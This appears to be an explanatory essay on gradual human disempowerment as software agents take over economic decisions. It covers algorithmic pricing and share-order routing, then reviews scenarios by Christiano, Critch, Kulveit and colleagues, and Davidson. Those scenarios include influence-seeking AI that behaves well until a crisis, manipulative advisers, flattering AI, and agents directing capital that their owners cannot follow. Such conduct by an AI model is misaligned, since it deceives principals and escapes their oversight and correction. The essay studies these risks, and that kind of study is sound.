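# Gradual loss of human understanding in economies run by autonomous software agents

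## Delegated economic decisions and what it means to understand them

Some researchers expect people to gradually lose their understanding of the economy as they and their firms hand more buying, selling, pricing and contracting to software. A software agent here is a program that places orders, sets prices, makes payments or enters contracts for a person or firm, called its principal, without the principal approving each action. Even without a dramatic breakdown, and even if every principal had good reasons for every handover, the result could be an economy that no person can explain or correct, in which programs direct a growing share of resources. Writers on AI risk treat this as one part of gradual disempowerment, their term for the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in many small steps.

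However widely the newest AI agents are used, people have delegated economic decisions to simpler programs for decades. Two ordinary transactions show how much of this delegation a customer already encounters without noticing.

### A kettle and 25 shares

When someone chooses a kettle on Amazon, several sellers may stock that model, sometimes including Amazon itself. The product page gives one seller's offer the prominent place, with buttons to buy immediately or add to the basket. This is the Featured Offer, commonly known as the Buy Box, as the *Notice of intention to accept commitments* from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) explains. Amazon's software selects the seller who gets it, so a customer who uses those buttons has chosen the kettle but left the choice of supplier to the software. *Investigating Nudges toward Related Sellers on E-commerce Marketplaces* (2024) reports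 that customers typically buy most products this way.

Other programs handle the rest of the purchase. The seller may use repricing software that tracks rivals and adjusts the price many times a day. The card issuer's fraud model approves or declines the payment. A logistics program sets the delivery date, and a credit-scoring program generates any offer to pay in instalments. When stock runs low, the seller's inventory software can reorder from a wholesaler. The banks later settle the payment among themselves, and Amazon takes its fees and passes the rest to the seller.

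Amazon keeps the Buy Box rule private, though it is known to include competitive pricing and measures of seller performance. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024) studied the rule by comparing winning offers with losing ones. In both the United States and India, a rival had a lower price in 25% of the Buy Boxes won by Amazon and its special merchants. This may be favouritism, but the audit could not rule out that the results match what customers want, since a shopper might pay a little more for a seller with a better record. Amazon has stated that profitability plays no part in the algorithm's design, and in Britain it has promised the CMA that it will use objectively verifiable and non-discriminatory criteria. Such criteria would help an inspector check the program, but would not by themselves explain to a shopper why a particular seller won the Buy Box at a given time.

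The share order is a better-documented case, because US regulators describe each step. *How Online Stock Trading Works*, a guide from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, follows an order for 25 shares of an invented company. The order goes first to the investor's broker, not straight to the market as many investors assume. The broker checks that it complies with the law and the firm's own policies, then chooses where to send it. All of this is "usually automated", according to FINRA's *What Happens When You Place an Online Stock Order?* (2025).

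The broker can send the order to many places. In January 2026, American shares traded on 17 exchanges and 33 alternative trading systems (venues that match buyers and sellers without being registered as exchanges), according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's proposal *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026). About half of all share volume traded off the exchanges. Most small investors' orders for immediate execution go to wholesalers, dealers that usually fill them from their own inventory and often pay the broker for sending them. Brokers typically divide their orders among several wholesalers and send more to those that have given better prices on average. So the broker may have chosen this order's wholesaler because of last quarter's statistics, for reasons unrelated to XYZ.

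A program also sets the price. Under the SEC's trade-through rule, a wholesaler may not fill the order at a price worse than the best protected quote on the exchanges. Research cited by the SEC found that wholesalers usually beat the best quote, doing so in 84% of trades where they filled the order entirely themselves. *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) reports that a senior SEC official expected the rule to end in the first quarter of 2027.

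Trades at Schwab, a large American broker, took an average of 0.08 seconds from submission to confirmation, an executive there told Kiplinger for *How a Stock Trade Actually Works*. The customer then sees a message that 25 shares traded at $10 each, for a total of $250. Settlement is slower. DTCC's *The Lifecycle of a Trade* explains that a clearing house steps in between the two sides, takes responsibility for completing the trade, and works out the net amounts that each firm owes. Shares and money then move electronically, and since May 2024 this has normally happened on the next business day, according to FINRA's *Understanding Settlement Cycles*.

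### Order books, market makers and speed

An exchange keeps an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell a share at stated prices. Suppose that sellers of XYZ offer 100 shares at $10.00, another 300 at $10.01 and 500 more at $10.05. An order to buy 25 shares is filled from the cheapest offer and costs $250. An order to buy 600 uses up the first two offers and takes 200 shares from the third, for a total of $6,013, or a little over $10.02 a share. Traders call a market liquid when people can buy or sell a lot quickly without moving the price much. A market can lose its liquidity without any trades, because sellers can cancel their offers.

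Much of it comes from market makers. The SEC's *Executing an Order* defines a market maker as a firm that stands ready to buy or sell a listed stock at publicly quoted prices. The firm earns the gap between its buying and selling prices, and loses money when it trades with someone who knows more about where the price is heading. When that risk rises, the firm widens the gap or stops quoting prices.

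Large investors therefore try to hide the size of their orders. A pension fund that wants to buy half a million shares gives its broker a "parent" order, and the broker's algorithm splits it into small "child" orders, which it sends to different trading venues over several hours. The SEC notes that brokers and clients judge the result for the parent order as a whole. A child order at a slightly worse price than one available elsewhere can look foolish by itself but still be part of a sensible plan.

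High-frequency trading is automated trading that places and cancels orders within thousandths of a second or less. Some high-frequency firms are market makers, and some profit from brief price differences between exchanges. The SEC now argues that its 2005 trade-through rule contributed to the race for speed by encouraging new exchanges and scattering the displayed offers among them, which rewarded whoever could react first. In a letter to the commission in September 2025, months before the SEC's proposal, the advocacy group Better Markets pointed out that high-frequency firms pay exchanges for fast data and for space for their computers in the exchanges' data centres.

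### How far a person can read the rule

The programs in these two stories do not all work alike, and the differences matter for anyone who wants an explanation.

The oldest kind follows fixed rules. A seller's repricing program might undercut the cheapest rival by one cent but never go below $12. If the kettle is priced at $13.49, anyone with access to the rule and the rival's price can explain why and work out what the price would have been if the rival had charged $15. But written rules do not stay simple. The broker Robinhood passed on to the SEC an estimate that American exchanges may offer as many as 2,000 variations of order types. Adam Nunes of the trading firm Hudson River described the result to the commission as "features to do one thing sitting on top of features to do another". Even when every rule is open to inspection, a competent engineer may not foresee what a combination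 of them will do.

A second kind of program learns by trial and error. Its designer specifies a goal, such as profit, and a set of permitted actions; the program tries them and shifts towards whatever has paid off. In a common method, Q-learning, it keeps a table with a value for every action *a* in every situation *s*, and after each attempt it revises the entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

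Here *r* is the profit just earned, and the last term is the best value in the table for the situation *s′* that followed. The number α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and γ sets how much future profit counts. If a seller has 15 possible prices and its program remembers its own last price and one rival's, there are 225 situations with 15 actions in each, so the table has 3,375 entries. A person can read all of them and see that $14 has the highest value when the rival last charged $13. But the reason it has that value lies in the history of trials, including whatever the rival was doing while the program learned. Larger systems replace the table with a neural network, in which even the individual numbers have no plain meaning.

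Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on text that can follow instructions, reason in words and, when connected to tools, act as agents. Their instructions can be easier to read than any code, and a clerk could check one such as "keep two weeks of packaging in stock, buy from whichever supplier offers the best value, and spend no more than $5,000." But the model turns "best value" into an order with one supplier through a calculation over a vast number of learned weights, and nobody can read the reason from those weights as they could read a rule. The agent can explain its choice on request, but the explanation is another output of the same model and may omit whatever decided the choice. A better test is to change the fact given as decisive in the explanation, run the agent again several times (the output can vary by chance) and see whether the order changes.

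Many working systems combine these. In the packaging example, the payment software could enforce the $5,000 limit with a fixed, fully readable rule, while the agent subject to that limit chooses suppliers by a process that people cannot read.

### Understanding, control and prediction

Understanding an event means being able to explain why it happened well enough to say what would have changed it. By this standard, a log of every step is not enough, and neither is a plausible story that would fit the opposite outcome equally well.

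A person can understand one decision, one firm's system, or a whole market in this sense without understanding the others. A kettle seller may know that the price fell at three o'clock because a rival cut first, but have no idea how the company's pricing, advertising and restocking programs affect one another over a month. An engineer may know a broker's routing system well enough to predict the effect of changing any setting, yet be unable to explain why the whole market dropped. Conversely, an economist can explain that a failed harvest raised the price of wheat, and that a good one would have kept it down, without knowing why any particular baker bought less.

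Control is the ability to stop or change what a system does, with or without understanding it. An exchange official can halt trading in a collapsing share without knowing why it is falling or at what price trading will resume. Prediction is also possible without understanding or control. A traveller who has watched one air route for years may forecast that fares will jump in the last week before departure, with no knowledge of the airline's pricing program and no power over it. Understanding, in turn, does not require prediction or control. A coffee roaster may understand that beans have become expensive because a frost killed the crop, even though the roaster did not foresee the frost and could not do anything about it.

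These distinctions matter because it is easy to mistake evidence of one ability for evidence of another. A firm that can switch its agents off has shown that it can control them, and if they have behaved as expected for a year, it has also shown that it can predict them under that year's conditions. It could do both even if no one could explain why an agent did something unexpected.

### The objection that nobody ever understood an economy

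If understanding means understanding the whole market, there is a serious argument that people never had any to lose, and economists made it long before software agents existed. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that the knowledge an economy runs on exists only as scattered and often contradictory fragments in the heads of separate people, and that no single mind could hold it all. Prices make up for this. If tin becomes scarce, because someone has found a new use for it or a source of supply has gone, the price rises and tin users economise without needing to know which happened. Hayek thought it "very significant" that the cause does not matter to them. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though perhaps only a handful know why tin became scarce.

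Hayek did not regard this ignorance as a defect. He wrote that people guided by prices "usually do not know why they are made to do what they do", and that a society that insisted on conscious direction would be limited to what one mind can survey. He quotes the philosopher Alfred Whitehead's view that civilisation advances by extending the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them. Delegating economic decisions to software seems to be another extension of this kind.

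*I, Pencil* (Read, 1958), the most popular version of the idea, argues that no single person knows how to make an ordinary pencil. The cedar comes from Oregon and northern California, the graphite from Ceylon, and the pumice in the eraser from Italy. Each material depends on many other suppliers, including the people who grow the loggers' coffee. The president of the pencil company, like everyone else involved, contributes only a tiny part of the know-how, and no one directs the whole process.

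This objection seems to me decisive enough that we have to revise the claim that automation will make people lose their understanding of the whole market.

 Its defenders have to point to something that people did have and could lose.

In Hayek's essay, knowledge is dispersed, but somebody holds each piece. A few people know why tin is scarce, and the "man on the spot" knows about the idle machine or the half-empty ship. Read's graphite miner understands graphite mining. Someone who wanted to know why pencils had become more expensive could trace the cause from the shop to the factory, then to the graphite importer, and finally to a mine where the pumps had failed. The chain might be long, but someone at every link could explain what had happened and what would have changed the outcome. If a program makes the decisions at one of those links, there may be nobody who can give that explanation.

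The reply somewhat overstates how well people understand their own decisions. An experienced buyer often acts on a hunch and makes up the reason afterwards, and Hayek himself stressed how much people rely on rules whose meaning they do not understand. Software is easier to examine in one respect. A firm that has kept the program and its inputs can change one input and run the decision again, which nobody could do with a shipping agent in 1945. That works for a single decision if the firm lets the inquirer use those records. It works less well for a market, because rerunning one firm's agent does not show how other firms' agents would have responded.

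Even before the newest agents arrived, people could not always easily reach someone who could explain a decision. According to the SEC, 785 of the 1,060 American brokers that originated share orders in January 2026 executed none of them themselves. If a customer of one of these brokers asks why an order was filled the way it was, the broker must ask another firm.

The securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis are a harder test, because people carried out nearly every step in creating them. Banks pooled mortgages into bonds, then pooled slices of those bonds into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which they divided again into slices that took losses in a fixed order. A CDO made from 100 bonds, each backed by 5,000 loans, would depend on half a million borrowers. A loan officer had approved each mortgage, a banker had designed the structure and an analyst had rated it. An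 investor could in principle have questioned all of these people.

Even combined, the answers would not have shown what mattered most, which was how far the loans would fail together. For example, a top slice might lose money only if ten bonds all fail, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing. The chance of a loss is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if the bonds always fail together. Loan officers could not have told which figure was closer to the truth from what they knew about individual borrowers.

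Large firms did no better at combining what their own staff knew. Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive until November 2007, told the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that before September of that year he had not known the bank's investment arm had kept more than $40 billion of top-rated CDO slices on its own books. The Citigroup employees who had built up the position could have explained it to anyone who asked.

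So the reply holds only for the individual links. Having a knowledgeable person at each one did not give anyone an understanding of the mortgage market as a whole, nor did it prevent the crash. Investigators could question those people afterwards and piece together who had known what, though the commission did not report until January 2011. Software agents could remove or improve this ability to reconstruct events, depending on what their principals record and whether anyone can work out from the records why an agent acted as it did.

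## Scenarios and arguments for a gradual loss of understanding and influence

People who expect software agents to destroy our ability to understand and influence the economy have made their case mainly through stories about the future. Most of the ideas come from five pieces written between 2016 and 2025, which differ in how the trouble starts. The earliest describes a future that its writer did not expect to happen.

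### From a battery company to a production web

In the blog post *Ascended Economy?*, Scott Alexander (2016) imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor hopes to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. Then the company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program that runs the business better. Each change raises profits. Later an algorithm-run investment fund buys the company, which now makes batteries for the trucks that carry raw materials to other automated firms. If this happened everywhere, automated banks would lend to automated companies that sold to one another, and the economy could keep growing without serving anybody.

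Alexander himself raised the obvious difficulty, which is that the first companies have to sell to people, the next ones sell to companies that sell to people, and the shares can ultimately be traced back to human owners. He could see only accidental ways around this. A firm that turns steel into mining robots and a firm that uses mining robots to produce steel might trade with each other indefinitely, without needing anyone else. Or small errors might build up along a chain of suppliers. If each of 100 firms in a chain preserved 99% of what its own customer wanted, only about 37% would be left at the far end. This calculation, which is not Alexander's, assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way, though customers usually complain when a supplier misjudges what they want. Alexander also doubted the whole scenario because he thought superintelligent AI would arrive, and change everything,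 before an automated economy had time to form.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explained in *What failure looks like* (2019) how errors might go uncorrected. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test messages until it finds one that persuades a voter to support its candidate, but these tests can't show whether the voter ought to do so. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well people can achieve the goals they can measure and the goals they care about. Police forces could cut reported crime by suppressing complaints. Investors could own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world, while advisers manipulated them into believing they had succeeded.

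At first people would notice such failures and fix the measures. As the economy grew more complicated, they would need automated systems to help fix them, and those systems would also be pursuing something measurable. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while. His essay also has a more violent ending, in which AI systems that seek influence behave well until a war or a natural disaster and then fail together, so badly that society cannot recover. Unlike the story about measurement, that ending requires AI systems with aims of their own.

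Competition is the main cause in the scenarios that another AI researcher, Andrew Critch (2021), describes in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. Software firms sell a "management assistant" that can do most of a manager's job, and companies that decline to use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as materials, construction and utilities, begin to trade mainly with one another. Critch calls the result a production web, a group of companies that can keep operating with no outside input. Human-run banks are too slow for these companies, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the payment records they used to audit. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them content. Goods are so cheap that it is hard to prove in court that consumers have been harmed. By the time people agree that the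 companies are dangerous, society depends on them too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up the farmland and drinking water.

Critch then tells other versions of the story. In one, companies automate the engineers before the managers. In another, some banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and the strict countries give in or lose importance. Every version ends the same way. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, who will get there no matter who leads, even if one of them wanders off for a minute. If competition works like that, correcting one company's agents will not change where the economy ends up. But Critch chose these endings, and showing that a real market behaves this way would take something like a natural experiment, in which a leading firm or a whole country dropped out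 and automation carried on at the same pace.

### Why institutions have served people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the most complete case that people could gradually lose influence. They give two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking, boycotting companies or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to do the work. The authors think this need is easy to underestimate, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that managed without human workers.

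In the US, by their figures, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for work has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. So people mostly make things for other people. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas benefit from supplying it, and because the customer earns money by working for others. If AI systems did the work, people would lose their wages and much of their influence over what the economy makes.

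Kulveit and colleagues expect other pressures besides competition to push firms this way. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must pay people a minimum wage, make social contributions and meet safety rules, but few equivalent requirements apply to software. Once students and companies expect software to take over a task, they stop investing in the skill, which makes the software even more attractive.

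The loss could take two forms. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, and may grow richer through stocks or public payments, but they control a shrinking share of decisions and resources. Official statistics could still look excellent. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy, because automated firms outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because suppliers no longer find it profitable to maintain things that only people use. Kulveit and colleagues place the loss of economic understanding at this extreme, where financial markets move too fast for people to take part and the economy becomes too complicated for them to make informed decisions or regulate it. But people might lose the ability to explain a market much earlier, while they are still rich and still own nearly everything in it.

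The authors apply the same reasoning to governments, which collect taxes from workers, recruit soldiers and police from the population, and rely on officials who sometimes refuse orders. A government that was funded by taxes on AI companies and policed its citizens with automated systems would have less reason to educate or listen to them, and less to fear from a revolt. In culture, ideas have so far needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could keep spreading such an idea. As an example of a mild version of the cultural loss, the authors point to many Indigenous peoples in North America today, who have better means than ever of making and sharing their art but are marginal in the countries around them.

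Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to rescue a failing one can make things worse, a possibility that none of the earlier stories considered in any detail. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government responds by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. That replaces the lost wages, but citizens now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. If the government also protects them from manipulative AI-made media, it gains power over what they read. Companies, meanwhile, can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising to prevent these measures, as tobacco companies did for decades to resist regulation. But the tobacco case supports the paper's argument less than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, because many governments eventually restricted advertising and smoking, and smoking rates fell. Institutions' influence on one another helped correct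 the harm as well as cause it, though slowly.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is mainly about national security, but a short passage on the erosion of control explains why people might be unable to reverse automation. Once automated operations set the pace of business, a company needs more automation to keep up. People who stop doing the work forget how, and halting the systems becomes like shutting down the power grid. People lose control through "small, apparently sensible decisions", without a coup. The passage gives no example of an industry where this has already happened.

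### The argument in five premises

Together these scenarios rest on five premises, though no author sets them out in exactly this form:

1. Delegation pays, and those who refuse it fall behind.
2. The joint conduct of many agents escapes explanation, even where people can explain each agent.
3. Resources follow the agents.
4. Institutions that need people less serve them less.
5. Correction becomes too costly before the harm is plain.

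A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone who accepts only the claims about delegation and explanation would expect an economy that nobody understands but that still makes its owners rich. Someone who rejects only the claim about correction would expect a bad period that people eventually fix.

### Competition and refusal

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes a typical sequence in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*. A financial firm's trading software outperforms human traders, so its rivals adopt AI too. Later, a company's board rejects its AI system's advice, and the share price plummets because the system had the better strategy. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours in an interview published in January 2026 that refusing to use AI would come to look irresponsible as well as expensive, and that a hospital using a human surgeon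 would seem as reckless as one that let a visiting child operate.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this leaves out politics. He argues that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers and include only feedback that makes matters worse. People have often resisted new technology, from the Luddites who protested against power looms in 1811–12 to the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023, and he expects stronger resistance as AI displaces skilled workers who know how to organise. He also expects Europe, China and the US to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so the world need not follow one path.

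He is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss checks and balances and explain why they expect them to fail. Some of his history also weakens his case, since he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. His railway example is better. In 1846 the British Parliament passed a law that settled a commercial dispute over the width of railway track, which shows that politics can override a contest between companies. But no authority has the power over every country's AI companies that Parliament had over the country's railways. Kulveit and colleagues fear that companies will try harder to evade rules that forbid more valuable activities, and that a country which enforces such rules alone will lose ground to the others.

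In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, Tom Davidson (2025) doubts that competition is as fierce as the scenarios require. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, they deal with one another repeatedly, and governments can regulate companies. Yet he grants that owners gain by delegating, and remarks that he could compete by letting AI systems make money for him with no oversight. This is a large concession about understanding, because an owner who never checks the systems will soon be unable to explain what they do, but Davidson does not concede that the owner would lose the money.

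*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI assistants in practice, suggests that people working alone will lose out to people working with AI before they have to compete with independent agents. If teams of people and AI are more efficient but their output reflects human values less well, work could drift away from what people want even though a person still takes part in all of it.

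How much firms gain by delegating to software agents, and whether firms that refuse lose business, are empirical questions. The answers may well differ by industry, for example between high-frequency trading and funeral services.

### Explaining many agents at once

A market can be hard to explain even if every agent in it can sensibly explain its own actions. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, describes how a single unusual input can make many agents that share a model fail in the same way at once. Each agent reaches the same conclusion with high confidence and none reports a problem, so their human supervisor sees what looks like agreement. Checking the agents one by one would miss the danger, as it did with mortgage bonds in 2008.

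Critch's own account contains a good argument against this premise. If he is right, competitive pressure to produce explains why people lose control in all his stories, and he says that less of that pressure and more cooperation between companies would have changed the outcome. This explains the behavior of a whole economy without requiring anyone to understand any individual agent. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch develop the idea, recommends looking at whether a market has monopolies, unions or captured regulators before looking at what particular firms do. Economists have always worked this way, and if Hayek was right that knowledge is scattered, they had little alternative.

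However, explanations of this sort are coarse. A regulator could use them to understand why companies keep automating, but not to find out why a particular market collapsed or whether a particular company is cheating its customers. The board members in Critch's story want to know whether their own company still serves people, and they cannot learn that from a theory of competition. The premise is therefore most believable for single events and for harms that someone has a reason to hide, and least believable for long trends.

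Both versions of Critch's scenario also leave open whether a regulator with good records and full authority could understand the companies. The companies' objectives are encoded in large networks of parameters that nobody can read, but the regulators fail for simpler reasons. In one version, the companies have moved to currencies that leave no usable record, though a law could require records. In the other, regulators demand reports but fail politically because other countries offer laxer rules. People can find out whether good records would be enough, because investigators have had to explain real crashes among trading programs, sometimes with very detailed records.

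### Who ends up with the resources

Davidson finds the economic part of the scenarios unconvincing. Even if human wages fell to nothing, he argues, income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. AI systems might start to earn wages, but anyone can make more of them by adding computers, so competition could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems. If it didn't, governments could tax the wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. He expects wealth to become extremely concentrated among human owners, and complains that Kulveit and colleagues say little about why AI systems would come to own anything.

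Owners can lose control of what they own, as the manipulated investors in Christiano's scenario do. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge that owners tend to lose power in times of rapid growth, as the English landed aristocracy did to industrial entrepreneurs. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the entrepreneurs were people who could legally keep what they earned. Software agents would need either the same right or principals who let them act as if they had it.

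Davidson himself points to a route that requires no property rights for machines. People would still own the resources, but AI systems could make more and more of the decisions about what to produce and buy on their behalf, while representing their interests imperfectly. This is the version of the premise worth defending, and it depends on whether owners would notice that their interests were being poorly served. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a special kind of company through which AI systems could act, says a human owner will not be inclined to let such a company's assets serve the AI's whims. That is surely true of an owner who can tell when this is happening, but one who can no longer explain what the company does may mistake a whim for a strategy, especially when profits are good.

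How quickly such a share could grow depends on the law and on how fast agents' holdings compound compared with everyone else's. Ownership protects people only while courts and police enforce it. On a Future of Life Institute podcast (2025), Duvenaud discussed how property rights could erode.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for the past 200 or 300 years because free people with secure property made those states grow. States that no longer need their citizens may stop treating them well.

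The main evidence is a comparison with rentier states, whose governments live largely on revenue from oil or other resources and so depend less on taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues use it, and so does the position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are prosperous countries whose citizens have little say in how they are governed. They are better examples of relative disempowerment than of ruin. Norway is harder to reconcile with the premise, because it was already a democracy when it found oil in the 1960s and has remained one. Perhaps what a government does with such revenue depends mostly on the institutions it had beforehand.

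Retired people are another difficult case for this argument. They do little paid work, but they vote, and rich democracies spend enormous sums on them. *How to Count AIs* also relies on voting when it responds to the charge that its AI-run companies would hasten disempowerment. It argues that people will keep the power to elect representatives, regulate AI and redistribute what it earns.

A defender of the premise can reply that pensioners were once workers and have working children who expect to retire, and that Norway has always needed its people's labour. Both replies are fair, but they also show how little evidence there is, because no state has ever governed a population whose work was worth nothing to it. Duvenaud's account of why states have been kind is one of several readings of history. Wars, religion, organised labour and ideas about rights may also be part of the explanation,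 and their influence may or may not outlast the need for workers.

Davidson accepts much of this premise but disputes the conclusion. He thinks ordinary citizens could well lose influence, but that it would pass to the owners, executives and officials who control AI. He cannot see how presidents and heads of AI companies would lose their own power if truthful AI advisers were warning them of it. Kulveit and colleagues describe leaders who still sign the laws while AI systems draft, interpret and implement them. This does not trouble Davidson as long as the systems are well aligned, meaning that they reliably do what the people they act for want. The two sides therefore disagree about whether anybody would remain in charge. The practical difference might be small for someone with no capital and no office, but it matters for the claim that *no person* could explain or correct the economy, because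 a few people could if Davidson is right.

### Time to correct course

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees. He said there would be no going back, because people would have no other way to get the work done and most of those acting in the world would not want the change reversed. Governments in Critch's scenario face the same problem, since they could shut down the production web only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

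Davidson replies that people handle gradual processes best. A coup or a sudden AI takeover may become visible only when it is too late to resist. A slow loss of influence would let people study the problem as it unfolded, with the help of much better AI than they have now, so he concludes that much of the work can wait. People would also have a strong reason to act if everyone were losing out.

He adds that handing decisions to AI could increase human control, because people are often selfish, badly informed and incompetent, and an aligned system might get them more of what they want than their own decisions could. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly suggests that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. An airline passenger who cannot fly a plane still decides where to go. But passengers know on landing whether they have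 reached the right city, while someone whose agent has managed their pension for 30 years may have no idea what a better agent would have achieved.

Davidson also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. Millions of AI systems, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people, would spend years working on alignment while the economy drifted. Either they would be faithful enough to make progress, which would shrink the problem, or they would sabotage the work, and people would face the more familiar danger of power-seeking AI. He allows for exceptions, such as a society that knows how to build truthful AI but chooses not to.

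Duvenaud calls good AI advice the biggest reason for hope and gives two reasons why it might fail. People can see a disaster coming and still be unable to coordinate against it, as with the First World War and with companies whose staff watch them grow more bureaucratic every year. Governments may also refuse to let citizens have AI that is entirely on the citizens' side, since it would help them organise against the government. Davidson's notes include his own attempt at the strongest version of the scenario, which he found more convincing than he had expected. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete to please customers who like flattery and dislike warnings. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, and those who object use less AI, start fewer companies and lose their share of the economy.

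A slower process delays both the point at which the harm becomes clear and the point at which reversal becomes impractical. The outcome depends on which comes first, so slowness alone does not settle who is right. Suppose a wholesaler profitably hands a little more of its purchasing to software agents each year and loses its last experienced buyer in the eighth year. If it first wants to overrule the agents in the tenth year, the extra time has not helped. A week's trial without the agents in the fifth year would have shown the wholesaler how dependent it was while it still had experienced buyers.

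*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes low influence from irreversible loss of influence. Disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. A firm may leave its payroll to a contractor for 20 years and still be able to switch contractors in a month. So even if agents make most of the decisions in some market, that alone is weak evidence about whether people could take those decisions back.

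### Fact and judgement

Researchers can already test the claims about delegation and explanation by comparing firms that delegate with similar firms that do not, and by checking how often investigators can reconstruct what a group of agents did. The claim about resources can be partly measured. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount those systems spend unsupervised, though someone would have to decide how little human attention makes spending unsupervised. The claims about institutions and correction rest mostly on judgement, because they concern a world in which human work has lost its value, and the available evidence consists of analogies with oil states, aristocrats and railways.

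Davidson and Duvenaud judge the risks very differently. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom", meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80% by 2100, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of the 80,000 Hours interview. The two estimates measure different things, and neither man derived his from data. 80,000 Hours says that it feels very uncertain.

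A scenario can help researchers check whether a series of steps is coherent and identify which step to test, but it cannot show that the steps are likely, and a vivid story can make them seem more likely. Someone who gave each of the five premises an independent 80% chance would give the whole argument only about a 33% chance. The premises are not independent, since owners who cannot explain what their agents do will also find it harder to keep control of their resources and to notice when something needs correcting. That makes the claim about explanation especially useful to test, and the past two decades of automated markets provide plenty of material for this.

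## How agents could come to direct resources that no person follows

Davidson may be right that people will go on owning the world's capital, but they could own it without directing it. Ownership usually combines legal title, the right to income and control over how the property is used, and these can be separated. A woman who owns a block of flats has legal title, so she can sell the building and a court will protect her claim to it. She also has the right to the rent left over after costs. Finally, she directs the property by picking the tenants, deciding when to replace the roof and choosing whether to borrow against the building to buy another. She could hand all these decisions to a software agent and remain the legal owner. Ten years later, she might own four buildings without knowing why the agent bought three of them.

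Index funds already separate ownership from control. An investor owns units of the fund and receives the gains. A published rule, such as holding the 500 largest companies in proportion to their market value, determines what the fund buys, and the fund's managers usually cast the votes that come with the shares. Economists have worried since at least the 1930s about a similar split in ordinary companies, where shareholders own the shares but managers decide how to spend the money.

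The examples of index funds and company managers are reassuring up to a point. Most shareholders know little about what their companies do and collect their dividends anyway. But an investor can read the index rule and work out what the fund will buy, and managers have to answer to auditors, directors and sometimes courts. An agent that picks investments by a process nobody can understand offers neither safeguard. Its owner can still move the money elsewhere, which is the strongest check on funds and managers, but that check works only if the owner can tell when to move it.

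### How fast a small share could grow

Suppose that agents direct 1% of all capital and people direct the other 99%. Capital directed by agents grows 12% a year, the rest grows 4%, and everybody reinvests everything. The ratio between the two starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 1.12/1.04 each year, so agents direct half when

(1.12 / 1.04)^t = 99, or t = ln 99 / ln(1.12 / 1.04) ≈ 62 years.

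The share of capital that agents direct can stay small for decades before it becomes large. If the capital they direct grows 12% a year, they direct only 8.5% of the total after 30 years, but 29% after 50. If it grows 30% a year, they direct half of the total after about 21 years.

The example assumes no withdrawals, no taxes and no falling returns, and all three are doubtful. If the owners spend half of what their agents earn, growth drops to 6% and the halfway point comes after about 241 years. If they spend two-thirds, growth drops to 4% and the agents' share never rises. A 25% tax on everyone's returns would cut the two rates to 9% and 3% and move the halfway point to about 81 years.

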